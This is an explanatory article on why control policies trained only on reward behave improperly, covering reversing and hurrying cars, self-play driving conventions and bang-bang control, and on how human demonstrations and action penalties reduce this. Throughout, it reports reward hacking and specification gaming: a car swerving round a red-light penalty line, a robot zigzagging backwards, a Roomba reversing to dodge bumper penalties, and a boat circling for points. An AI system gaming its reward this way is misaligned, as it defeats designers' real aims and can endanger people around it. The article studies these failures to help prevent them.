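# Improper behaviour in control policies trained only on reward, and how human demonstrations suppress it

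## What does it mean for a trained controller to behave improperly?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. Engineers write a rule that awards points for results, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's controller over many attempts so that it earns more points. Controllers trained this way can drive simulated cars, steer robots and beat strong players at games, but they can also earn points in ways that no competent human operator would accept. For example, a simulated car can drive the whole way to its destination in reverse and still earn full points, because it arrives without hitting anything or leaving the road.

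In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent trained only to reach its destination safely "may very well" end up driving there backwards, sideways or in the oncoming lane, unless the reward forbids it. The example is hypothetical, and they give no count of cars that drove this way. But the rules of the simulator in which they trained their own driving policies would give the reversing car a full score, and the simulator is a convenient example for introducing the subject's vocabulary.

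### Inside the car

Ten times a second, the simulator gives the controller an *observation* made up of 1,124 numbers. These describe the car's speed and size, the position of its goal, up to 31 other road users within 50 metres and up to 128 pieces of nearby road. The controller turns these numbers into an *action*, which sets how far the car moves forward or backward in the next tenth of a second, how far it shifts sideways and how much it turns. The car can move up to 3.5 metres forward or backward in each step. Limits on acceleration and sliding rule out some impossible motions, such as travelling purely sideways, but they allow the car to reverse.

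The rule that leads from observation to action is the *policy*, here a neural network with about 650,000 adjustable numbers. A policy seldom names one action outright. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a map from each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions, and the simulator then draws an action from that distribution. (The state is the whole situation; the observation is the part of it that reaches the controller.)

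*Reward* is the number of points a controller receives at each step. Cornelisse and colleagues used a minimal reward: +1 when the car comes within two metres of its goal, −1 when it hits something or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise. The direction the car faces does not affect the reward. In their test, a car scores 1 if it reaches its goal without hitting anything or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

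Training does not aim at the reward of a single step but at the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards in a drive with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Cornelisse and colleagues set it at 0.99. A car that reaches its goal after 50 steps, or five seconds, has a return of 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, and one that takes 100 steps has about 0.37. These returns are the same whether the car drives forwards or backwards. The learning algorithm runs the policy, compares the returns that followed different actions, makes the actions that did better more likely, and repeats the process. Cornelisse and colleagues trained for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving.

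In *self-play*, a single policy typically controls every agent in the simulated traffic. *CounterPlay* (2026) notes that the training situations therefore change as the policy's behaviour changes. Self-play supplies unlimited traffic without human recordings, but the policy practises only with copies of itself. *CounterPlay* lists driving conventions that do not fit human behaviour as one of the method's known limitations.

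A *demonstration* is a recording of a human doing the task, stored as observations and the actions taken. Cornelisse and colleagues built theirs from public traffic recordings from Waymo, the self-driving car company, using segments of about nine seconds in which an expert drove the car by hand. The recordings contain positions and headings but not pedal movements, so the researchers calculated the action that would move a simulated car from each recorded position to the next, a tenth of a second later.

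*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy on recorded pairs of observations and human actions, raising the probability that the policy gives to the action the human took in response to each observation. It uses no reward. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that a reward is defined for every situation, whereas cloning gives guidance only for the situations in the recordings. A reward can also rank bad outcomes, for example by penalising a crash more than hard braking. A recorded action shows what the driver did, but not how bad the alternatives were.

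The last tool, the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), measures how far one policy departs from another. The divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the sum, over all actions, of P's probability for the action times the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. Suppose a car on an open road has only two actions, and a policy cloned from human drivers gives "forward" a probability of 0.99 and "reverse" 0.01. A policy trained on reward alone might give each 0.50. If P is the human policy and Q is the trained one, the divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.50), or about 0.64. If the two are swapped, it is about 1.61.

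| Trained policy (forward / reverse) | Human policy first | Trained policy first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. When the human policy comes first, the divergence grows mainly because the trained policy gives too little probability to what people usually do. When the trained policy comes first, it grows mainly because that policy often does what people rarely do. Both orders give the same value in the bottom row only because the numbers there mirror each other.

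### Failure, reward hacking and foreign manner

A policy can fail in the ordinary sense, by not doing its task, and this kind of failure shows up in its score. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car, and tested them in the CARLA driving simulator. The car became blocked in 17% of the scenarios, sometimes halfway round a tight turn that it had enough room to finish.

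In *reward hacking*, a policy's score rises while the designer's real aim suffers. To make cars stop at red lights, the Tartu simulator draws a line across the lane entering the junction and penalises any car that crosses it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations by one of their policies and attributed about 84% to a mismatch between the simulators over when a car counts as having passed the light. In the remaining 16%, the car avoided the penalty without stopping by swinging into the oncoming lane and going around the end of the line.

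*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a testable definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving, such as a standard model of human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true aim was a short total commute for everybody, and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated under human-like driving, but when the researchers trained a policy to raise average speed, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the base policy. Knox and colleagues dislike the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent for correctly optimising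 a flawed reward.

A policy can also achieve the stated aim in a way unfamiliar to the people who normally do the job, as the reversing car does. *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes a different case, in which a small robot running a learning algorithm on board was meant to follow a marked path. It learned to zigzag slowly backwards so that it could repeat the first straight stretch and collect reward without taking the bends. The robot never completes the course, whereas the car reaches its destination. The car's behaviour is therefore improper only if people wanted something more than a safe arrival.

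A reward rarely captures everything people want from a controller. Knox and colleagues list what a full account of good driving might have to include: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars and the climate. Whatever the designer leaves out has no influence on the score. Their simplest example is a reward for progress that omits the passengers. A policy trained on it may accelerate hard and jerkily, since discomfort doesn't lower its score. *SPACeR* (2025) describes a similar pattern in self-play, where rewards for reaching goals and avoiding collisions can lead to unnatural acceleration towards the goal and overly sharp manoeuvres to avoid a crash.

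Human drivers take care of most of these things without being told, because the usual way of driving is comfortable, causes moderate wear and is predictable to others. A policy that drives differently may therefore fail several unstated aims at once, and whether that counts as reward hacking depends on how much the true aim includes. By the test of Laidlaw and colleagues, the reversing car passes if the true aim is safe arrival, but the same drive probably fails if the aim also includes a passenger who can see where she is going and a cyclist who can guess what the car will do next.

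Failing to stop at a stop sign is improper, but it is only sometimes dangerous. Sisask and colleagues gave no penalty for driving over a stop line, because their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs and yield signs are much more common in Tartu. CARLA counts failures to stop, and the researchers watched recordings of 117 of them. In 62% the junction was empty or the car had no need to interact with anyone there. In another 24% the car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. A driving examiner would object to all 117, although most harmed nobody. A habit of always stopping at the sign would also have applied in the dangerous cases, which is presumably part of the reason for having it.

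A policy's score can also hide the harm done by driving unlike a human. On 10,000 unseen scenarios, Cornelisse and colleagues compared a policy trained on reward alone with one also trained to stay close to human driving, based on 30 minutes of human data. The two scored almost the same, 0.967 and 0.968. But when the other vehicles followed recorded human trajectories, the reward-only policy caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios and the other policy in 0.7%. The policy trained to stay close to human driving left the road more often (1.4% against 0.6%), and the score treats collisions and leaving the road alike.

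*Improper behaviour* is action that scores well but that competent human operators would reject or would not recognise as a way of doing the task. Plain failure does not count because it does not score well. The swerve round the red-light line counts, and so does the reversing car, whatever one decides about its true aim. What counts as improper depends on who the operators are. Knox and colleagues note that values, preferences and driving culture may differ substantially between regions, so a manoeuvre that local drivers expect in one city could count as improper in another.

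### Why the operators' judgement counts

Even if a machine does its job, it matters whether a human would have done it that way, mainly because people have to live and work around the machine. Cornelisse and colleagues describe driving as a game of mixed motives, in which each driver has her own destination but reaches it safely only by coordinating with others through shared norms and expectations. A pedestrian who sees the back of a car assumes that it is moving away. If the car is reversing, she is wrong, and the car's record of safe arrivals is little evidence that she will be safe, because it was collected among copies of the same car.

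Improper behaviour also makes it harder for operators to take over. In the robot experiments of *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), a human could take control from the trained agent, or hand it back, at any time. Test cars on public roads carry safety drivers for the same purpose, and California requires companies to report how many miles their cars cover per *disengagement*, when the autonomous mode shuts off or the safety driver steps in. A safety driver decides when to step in largely by comparing what the car is doing with what she would do herself. If the car always drives strangely, she cannot easily tell an odd but sound manoeuvre from the start of an accident. She may then intervene far too often, or get used to the oddness and intervene too late. When she does take the wheel, she inherits a situation she would never have created,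 such as a car travelling backwards at speed.

Some controllers are useful mainly because they behave like people. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated racing drivers so that engineers can test changes to a car's suspension, aerodynamics or engine settings before a professional drives it. A policy that sets a fast lap by exploiting a quirk of the simulator, or by working the controls unrealistically, has little practical value because engineers can't use it to predict how a professional would handle the car. Ju and colleagues add that policies trained purely on reward can be hard to interpret and trust when human behaviour is the standard of comparison.

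An unfamiliar way of acting is not necessarily worse than the human way. Operators can be wrong, and some strange actions turn out to be better. Copying humans also doesn't guarantee competence. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows two versions of the same driving model placed close to the edge of the road, where only a slow and careful turn will keep the car on it. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back to its lane, while the version cloned from expert drivers steers too little and drifts off the road. This is only one example, but a plausible explanation is that self-play often brings the car to the road's edge, while recordings of good drivers rarely include that situation.

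## Why does a policy reverse, rush or take the wrong side of the road?

A learning algorithm compares ways of doing a task only by their returns. If the human way earns the same return as another, training doesn't favour it, and if it earns slightly less, training tends to remove it. A policy trained on reward alone will therefore drive like a person only where human driving earns the highest return, or by chance.

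### Ties

The reward in driving experiments can be very simple. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) gave each simulated car +1 for coming within two metres of its goal before time ran out, and 0 otherwise. They left out any reward for getting closer to the goal, keeping a safe distance or following the rules of the road, because they wanted those habits to come from human data.

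At each of 80 steps, the car chose one of 651 combinations of acceleration and steering. That allows about 10²²⁵ sequences of actions, although many end early in a crash or an arrival. In any one scene, the discounted return can take at most 81 values: one for each step at which the car might arrive, and zero if it never does. An enormous number of different drives therefore have the same return. Cornelisse and colleagues call this reward underspecification and blame it for the habits that self-play agents develop among themselves but that don't work with people.

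When two ways of driving earn the same reward, chance decides which one the policy learns. Suppose a stopped van blocks the lane, and the car can pass it on the left or the right in the same number of steps. An untrained policy tries both. The algorithm makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, but over many attempts the two sides turn out equally well, so training does not consistently favour either. A few lucky passes on the left will still make left a little more common in the next batch of attempts. If the probability drifts far enough, the policy hardly ever passes on the right and gets little experience that could change its habit. A second training run with different random starting values could end with the opposite habit.

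A near-tie has much the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a drive that takes one step longer earns 1% less reward, and random variation in traffic can easily hide a difference that small.

A near-tie in reward may explain one habit of the policies that Sisask and colleagues trained on the map of Tartu. The researchers built 128 scenarios in which the car had to turn but started in the wrong lane. It turned from the wrong lane only once. Before right turns it changed lanes almost immediately in about 90% of cases, but before left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn. A driver following behind would much prefer the early change, but the reward has no term for when to change lanes, and either timing gets the car round the corner. Sisask and colleagues don't explain why left and right turns differ, so a near-tie is only one possible cause.

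### A goal behind the car

Reversing can give a strictly higher return than driving forwards. Suppose the goal lies behind the car on an empty road. The car can reverse to it in 40 steps, or turn round and drive there forwards in 90. The only reward is 1 on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 0.99⁴⁰, about 0.669, for reversing and 0.99⁹⁰, about 0.405, for turning round. An algorithm that tries both often enough will settle on reversing.

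The obvious remedy is a penalty for each step in reverse. Later penalties count for less, just as later rewards do, so a penalty of c on each of the 40 steps lowers the return by c × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) / (1 − 0.99), or about 33.1c. Reversing and turning round have equal returns when 0.669 − 33.1c = 0.405, so c is about 0.008. Any larger penalty makes turning round the better choice.

| Discount factor | Return from reversing | Return from turning round | Penalty per reversing step that makes them equal |
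|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.914 | 0.0012 |
| 0.99 | 0.669 | 0.405 | 0.0080 |

Without discounting, the drives earn the same total reward, so even the smallest penalty is enough to separate them. With discounting, the penalty has to outweigh the value of the time that reversing saves, so the penalty needed depends on the road. If turning round takes a three-point turn with ten steps in reverse, starting at the 21st step, the penalty has to rise to about 0.0105.

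The same penalty applies where reversing is correct. A car that backs out of a parking space for 30 steps and then drives forwards for 60 arrives after 90 steps, so its return without the penalty is 0.405. A penalty of 0.008 per reversing step cuts that to about 0.20, although a human driver would have left the space the same way.

How much this matters depends on the task. *MADRaS* (2020), which describes a simulator for training racing cars, used a fixed penalty of −1 if the car turned backwards. That penalty does little harm on a race track, because a car that is racing properly almost never needs to face the wrong way. Parking often involves reversing, so *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking, penalises changes between forward, stationary and reverse, but not steady reversing. In the example above, that rule would make matters worse, because reversing all the way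 to the goal takes at most one change of direction, while a three-point turn takes several.

There is little evidence of cars doing this, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. Cornelisse and colleagues warn of reversing and sideways driving but don't report how often either happens, and cars in their simulator probably have few occasions to reverse. The simulator takes each car's starting position and goal from recordings of human traffic, so most goals presumably lie ahead, and a car would have to turn round before it could reverse to one.

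Sisask and colleagues penalise a car for driving while facing the wrong way. At its highest setting, the penalty is about 0.025 for every tenth of a second that the car faces against its lane. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, so one second of facing the wrong way cancels the reward for one waypoint. They do not describe any car that reversed to its destination.

The observed cases come from small robots. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list associated with the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, includes the zigzagging robot that Vamplew described. According to the list, the robot could only turn left, turn right or move forward, but it learned to reverse by alternating left and right turns.

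The list's other reversing robot is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner connected it to a neural network, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on its back. The penalty depended on sensor presses, so the Roomba could avoid it while hitting as much furniture as before. The car in the worked example, by contrast, still achieves the purpose of its reward by arriving safely.

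The Roomba example comes from a Twitter post under the name Custard Smingleigh. It is an anecdote with no published data to support it, although the explanation is simple and believable.

Such lists also can't show how often these shortcuts occur. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) called them common and had collected around 60 examples by then, but nobody knows how many training runs produced none. The selection also favours spectacular cases. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, restricts it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", so a policy that merely drives too fast would probably not qualify.

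### Haste

Discounting also affects a car whose goal lies straight ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, arriving one second later reduces the reward by almost 10%. Few human drivers value a second so highly. Cornelisse and colleagues say that a person wants to arrive on time and is *satisficing*, or settling for what is good enough, whereas the policy is optimising. In their tests, policies trained on reward alone finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for policies also trained to stay close to human driving.

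This pressure can make a risky manoeuvre worthwhile. Suppose a car can wait for other traffic and arrive in 50 steps, or cut through a gap and arrive in 30. Waiting gives a return of 0.605, and cutting through gives 0.740 if it works. If it fails, the car crashes after ten steps, which ends the drive with a reward of −1, or −0.904 after discounting. Cutting through therefore has the higher expected return whenever the chance of a crash is below about 8%. For a human driver, an 8% chance of a crash would be an unacceptable risk to take to save two seconds.

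The figure depends on the penalty for a crash. Cornelisse and Vinitsky removed a crashed car from the scene but did not subtract any reward, so the car lost only the reward it would have earned by arriving. With that rule and the same discount, cutting through would be worthwhile up to a crash risk of about 18%.

Designers can weaken the pressure to hurry by moving the discount factor closer to 1. At 0.999, a one-second delay reduces the discounted reward by only about 1%. Removing the discount would make every arrival before the deadline equally good, so the reward would favour neither hurrying nor driving at a human pace. The deadline also favours speed. In the 80-step episodes that Cornelisse and Vinitsky used, the 90-step drive from the reversing example would receive no reward.

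Some rewards encourage haste more directly by giving points for speed. *MADRaS* made the reward grow with the car's speed only up to a target, so driving faster than that earned nothing extra. This cap is a hand-written form of satisficing. Its stated purpose was to stop the agent from collecting reward by driving fast and crashing instead of finishing the race.

An agent that can collect a reward repeatedly may never reach its destination. *Specification Gaming Examples* summarises the best-known case, a boat race that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described in 2016. The agent went round in a circle, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race.

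An invented example shows why this can be the best policy. If a target is worth 1 point and the boat can hit one every ten steps forever, the discounted return is 0.904 / (1 − 0.904), or about 9.5. A prize for finishing would have to be worth more than 9.5 points to make finishing the better policy, even if the boat could collect it immediately. Unlike the Roomba example, the boat race was reported by the company that trained the agent, but the report is ten years old and concerns a game.

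An older example on the list is a simulated bicycle that Randlov and Alstrom trained in 1998. The bicycle earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost none for moving away, so it learned to circle the goal. The bare +1 for arrival avoids both problems because a car can collect it only once, but it gives no guidance about how to get there.

### Conventions among copies

A driver's best action depends on what other road users do. Driving on the left is correct in Britain but would be very dangerous in France. A set of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. A *convention* is one of several equilibria that a group could have settled on.

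Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tested how such conventions form in training. Ten agents moved around a grid of roads, each seeing only its own surroundings and the position of its goal. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, after which it received a new one. It lost 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Some of the 20 training runs, each 800,000 episodes long, produced agents that kept to the left of the road, and others produced agents that kept to the right.

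Agents with either convention earned high rewards alongside the agents they had trained with. When the researchers put an agent from one run among nine from a run with the other convention, it earned less. They could not have predicted this from its training score, because it had earned that score only among agents that shared its convention.

A smaller version of the game shows how a group tips one way. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each keeps to its own left or its own right. Using the rewards from the experiment, each car receives:

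| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **This car keeps left** | +1 | −5 |
| **This car keeps right** | −5 | +1 |

If half of all cars keep right, both choices have an expected value of −2, so the game starts as a tie. If chance raises the share that keeps right to 60%, keeping right is worth −1.4 and keeping left −2.6. Training then makes keeping right more common, which widens the difference. A tie over how to pass a stopped van can last indefinitely, but here a chance imbalance grows until the cars settle on one side, after which no car can do better by switching alone.

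The small game also suggests why agents in the experiment could get stuck never moving. Until more than five-sixths of the cars agree on a side, a car loses points on average by driving, so it does better to stay where it is. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoided this problem by raising the collision penalty gradually over the first 400,000 episodes.

Drivers can choose between only two conventions for which side of the road to use, but other tasks allow far more. In a second experiment, one agent had to tell another which of three landmarks to approach, using a vocabulary of 20 meaningless symbols. There are at least 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. Agents that had trained separately could not communicate when paired.

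Self-play doesn't necessarily find the best convention either. In a third experiment, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point, or hunt a stag by stepping on it together, for 5 points each. An agent that hunts while its partner is still incompetent gets nothing, and none of the pairs trained by ordinary self-play learned to hunt together. The convention a group settles on can depend on which habits earn reward early in training, when every agent is still bad at the task.

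Self-play has worked much better in games such as Go, and Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds. Drivers, however, mostly want to avoid hitting each other, and a strategy that works perfectly in one equilibrium can cause a crash in another.

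Cornelisse and Vinitsky apply the argument to driving. They argue that self-play agents have no prior reason to prefer one side of the road, and may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times would allow, since each is dealing with copies of itself. Both claims rest on reasoning rather than measurement. If a simulator starts its cars where human drivers were, or lined up with their lanes, the starting positions probably already favour the correct side. The agents are then more likely to differ from human drivers on finer points, such as who gives way and how much room to leave.

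Sisask and colleagues tested which car gives way in 63 scenarios where two copies of their policy met at a junction or roundabout. One copy was on the main road, and the other came out of a side road marked with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, the outcome changed in only one scenario. The copies reliably settled who went first, apparently without using the markings that human drivers rely on. The test did not include human drivers, so it cannot show whether the policy would also pull out in front of one.

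Other tests put the policy among cars that were not copies of it. In the CARLA simulator, it sometimes moved out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the situation. In scenarios based on Waymo's recordings, where a simple car-following formula controlled the other vehicles, the researchers examined 56 failures. In 13% of them the car had left too little room when passing another vehicle, and in 11% it had moved into another vehicle's lane and been hit. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on the cooperation of others. Cornelisse and colleagues saw something similar in videos of their own reward-only policies, which drove through narrow gaps where policies trained with human data waited.

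The clearest measurement is from Cornelisse and Vinitsky, whose reward-only self-play policy had a collision rate on unseen scenes of 8.9% when it controlled every vehicle and 27.3% when it controlled one vehicle among recorded human drivers. Some of that increase comes from using recordings rather than from conventions. A recorded car follows its old path whatever happens, and will drive into a vehicle that a real driver would have braked for.

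## Why do learned policies switch their controls so fast and so hard?

A policy trained only on reward often pushes its controls to their limits and switches between them many times a second. Engineers call control that uses only the extreme settings *bang-bang control*. A simple thermostat works this way, turning the heating fully on or fully off. A car driven this way would jump between full throttle and full braking. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, note that rapid oscillation wears out components, makes a machine unpleasant to use and can make it unsafe.

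Some of this switching earns reward because pushing the controls to their limits is the fastest way to do the task. Some of it earns nothing and comes from flaws in the trained network. Smoothing the controls lowers the score if the switching was useful, but may not lower it otherwise.

### When the limits are the best settings

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain useful switching with a result from control theory, Pontryagin's maximum principle. They consider a machine whose state s changes at the rate

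ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

Here a is the action, a number between −1 and 1. f(s) describes what the machine does by itself, such as continuing to roll, and g(s) describes how strongly the control affects it. The control's effect is proportional to the action, so doubling the thrust doubles the acceleration it produces. The aim is to maximise the total over time of r(s) − c(a), a reward for the state minus a penalty for the action.

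The principle gives each component of the state a price, p, which is roughly the extra future reward that a slightly larger value of that component would bring. The prices change as the machine moves. At every moment, the best action is the one that maximises

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

Only two terms in this expression depend on the action, so the best action maximises σa − c(a), where σ = p·g(s) is the value of pushing the control a little further.

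When the reward doesn't penalize actions, the only term left to maximize is σa, which is a straight line in a. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the best action is 1 when σ is positive and −1 when σ is negative, however close σ is to zero.

When the penalty is the absolute value |a|, as with fuel, the benefit of a push outweighs its penalty only if σ is above 1 or below −1. Between those values the best action is 0. The resulting policy, called *bang-off-bang* control, either pushes fully in one of the two directions or coasts.

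A quadratic penalty, a², has a larger effect. The expression σa − a² peaks at a = σ/2, so the best action varies smoothly with σ and reaches a limit only when |σ| ≥ 2.

A simple example is a puck of unit mass on a frictionless track. It must move one unit of distance, starting and ending at rest, and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. Here σ is the value of extra speed. σ falls at a constant rate during the trip, starting positive, when extra speed brings the puck closer to its target, and ending negative, when the puck has to brake to remove any extra speed. If actions carry no penalty, the puck should therefore accelerate fully for the first half of the trip and brake fully for the second. It covers half a unit in each second, so it arrives after 2 seconds.

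A gentler controller might reduce the acceleration linearly from 1 to −1 over a time T. The puck then travels T²/6, so covering a distance of 1 takes √6 ≈ 2.45 seconds. The puck could cover the same distance in the same time by thrusting fully for 0.52 seconds, coasting, and braking fully for the last 0.52 seconds.

| Way of moving the puck | Time (seconds) | Total of \|a\| over the trip | Total of a² over the trip |
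|---|---|---|---|
| Full thrust, then full braking | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Full thrust, coasting, full braking | 2.45 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Acceleration falling in a straight line | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0.82 |

The gentlest trip takes 22% longer but cuts the total of a² by 59%. Most people would probably accept that trade in a car. A reward that only counts arrival does not include the last two columns, so the discounting that makes a policy hurry to its goal also makes it switch its controls fast and hard.

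The derivation does not determine the action if σ stays at exactly zero for a while. It also assumes continuous time, whereas a learned policy acts in steps. Seyde and colleagues argue that the steps in common benchmarks, at 40 to 100 per second, are short enough for the result to hold approximately, and their experiments support this.

### Policies with only two settings

Seyde and colleagues trained policies without intermediate motor settings to find out how much those settings contribute. The tasks came from a standard set of simulated bodies and included running on four legs, walking on two and swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. An ordinary policy for such tasks outputs a bell curve over each motor's possible settings. The restricted policy outputs only the probability of choosing each motor's maximum rather than its minimum, so a body with six motors has 2⁶, or 64, possible actions.

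With four quite different learning algorithms, the restricted policies generally did about as well as the ordinary ones, though one algorithm did worse with two settings on the cart and pole, and another did badly at spinning an object with a finger. The restricted policies also lost points where the reward included a penalty for actions. For example, they could swing the pole up and keep it there, but they were penalized for still using full force when almost none was needed.

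On several tasks, the ordinary policies chose settings near the limits most of the time, although they could have chosen anything in between. On the cart and pole, where actions carried a penalty, the ordinary policy used extreme forces to swing the pole up and then small forces to balance it, much as the theory predicts.

Better exploration during training can't fully explain why extreme actions do well. Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to copy an ordinary policy that had already been trained, giving some the full range of settings and others only the extremes. The copies did not have to discover how to do the task, and the two kinds still performed similarly on every task except walking with a humanoid body.

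The two kinds of policy also performed similarly when the bodies' mass or friction changed, or when sensor noise and delays were added. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a heavy body smooths out abrupt commands before they affect its movement. These experiments were all run in simulation, where motors do not wear out. They show that the benchmarks rarely reward moderate commands, but provide much less evidence about whether a real robot could withstand such a controller.

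### Shaking that earns nothing

The policy needs to reverse the puck's thrust only once. If it reversed the thrust forty times on the way, most of those reversals would cancel out. Rapid variation in the controls that earns no reward is called *jitter*.

Researchers often measure such variation with a smoothness score. Kwak and Hwang use this version, in which lower values mean smoother control:

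Sm = (2 / (n × fₛ)) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + Mₙfₙ)

The calculation splits the recorded settings of a control into n waves of different frequencies. M₁ and f₁ are the amplitude and frequency of the first wave, and so on, and fₛ is the number of settings recorded per second. In recordings of equal length, a wobble of the steering wheel at five cycles a second scores ten times as high as an equally wide sweep at half a cycle a second. The score doesn't measure whether a fast movement was useful, and it works best for comparing policies on the same task.

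One cause of jitter is a network that reacts too strongly to small changes in its input. Suppose a steering policy moves its command by 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, for every 10 centimetres that the car seems to drift sideways. If the position sensor wavers by 2 centimetres between readings, the command jumps by 0.1 each time, even when the car is centred. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) expresses the rate at which the action changes as the network's sensitivity multiplied by the combined rate of change of the true state and the sensor noise. A policy can therefore look smooth in a simulator with perfect sensors but shake on a real machine.

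They tested the effect of noise by adding random errors to the observations of an ordinary policy for a one-legged hopping robot. Each error was at most half the usual variation of that reading. The smoothness score rose from 1.16 to 1.94, and the return fell by half.

Jitter can also come from the training signal. In *actor-critic* methods, a network called the actor is the policy, and a second network, the critic, estimates the return that will follow each action. Training adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimated returns. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* that an irregular critic is the root cause of jitter, because it pushes the actor toward different actions in nearly identical situations.

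They prove that a small change in the state moves the critic's highest-rated action by at most M/μ times that change. M is the largest rate at which the slope of the critic's estimate changes as the state changes, and μ measures how sharply the estimate peaks around the best action. With M = 2 and μ = 4, a change of 0.1 in the state moves the best action by at most 0.05. If the peak is nearly flat, with μ = 0.2, the same change can move the best action by up to 1, which is half the range from −1 to 1.

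Lee and colleagues found that the slope pointed in roughly opposite directions at two consecutive moments in about 25% of steps for a pendulum and 9% for a simulated walker. Such frequent reversals make their explanation plausible, at least for actor-critic methods.

The proof assumes that the best action lies strictly inside the limits, so it does not cover bang-bang control. Lee and colleagues write that policies of this type rarely reach the limits in practice. This is hard to reconcile with what Seyde and colleagues observed, although the two groups used different algorithms and benchmarks. The analysis behind a later method, *POISE* (2026), requires a proper peak inside the limits that moves continuously from one step to the next. On the hopping and walking tasks, only about a tenth of the states met all these conditions, even though the training had favoured a well-shaped critic. The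 theory may point to the right remedy, but it describes a minority of the situations that these policies encounter.

### Penalties on force and movement

The derivation suggests that penalizing large actions would reduce hard switching. Seyde and colleagues found that a quadratic penalty reduced the use of extreme settings but could also stop a policy from learning at all.

The penalty on force caused trouble when rewards were rare. In these versions of the tasks, a policy that used full force on every motor lost 0.5 points at each step, while a step could earn at most 1 point and earned nothing until the body was already moving fairly well. An untrained policy incurs the penalty immediately and has not yet earned any reward, so it loses the fewest points by staying still. The ordinary policies did roughly that and ended with returns of about zero. The policies with only two settings solved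 the same tasks, because they incurred the full penalty whatever they did and could not reduce it by staying still.

A penalty on large actions also punishes a driver for holding the wheel steadily in a long bend. To prevent fast switching, designers can penalise changes in the action instead. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three such penalties. They subtract from the reward, at each step, a weight multiplied by the square of one of these quantities:

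first order: aₜ − aₜ₋₁

second order: aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂

third order: aₜ − 3aₜ₋₁ + 3aₜ₋₂ − aₜ₋₃

Here aₜ is the current action and aₜ₋₁ the one before it. The first quantity is the change in the action, the second is the change in the first, and the third is the change in the second. The policy's observation also includes its last three actions, because the penalty for the next action depends on them.

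| Last four settings of the control | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 (steady turn) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (one jump) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 (constant switching) | 4 | 16 | 64 |
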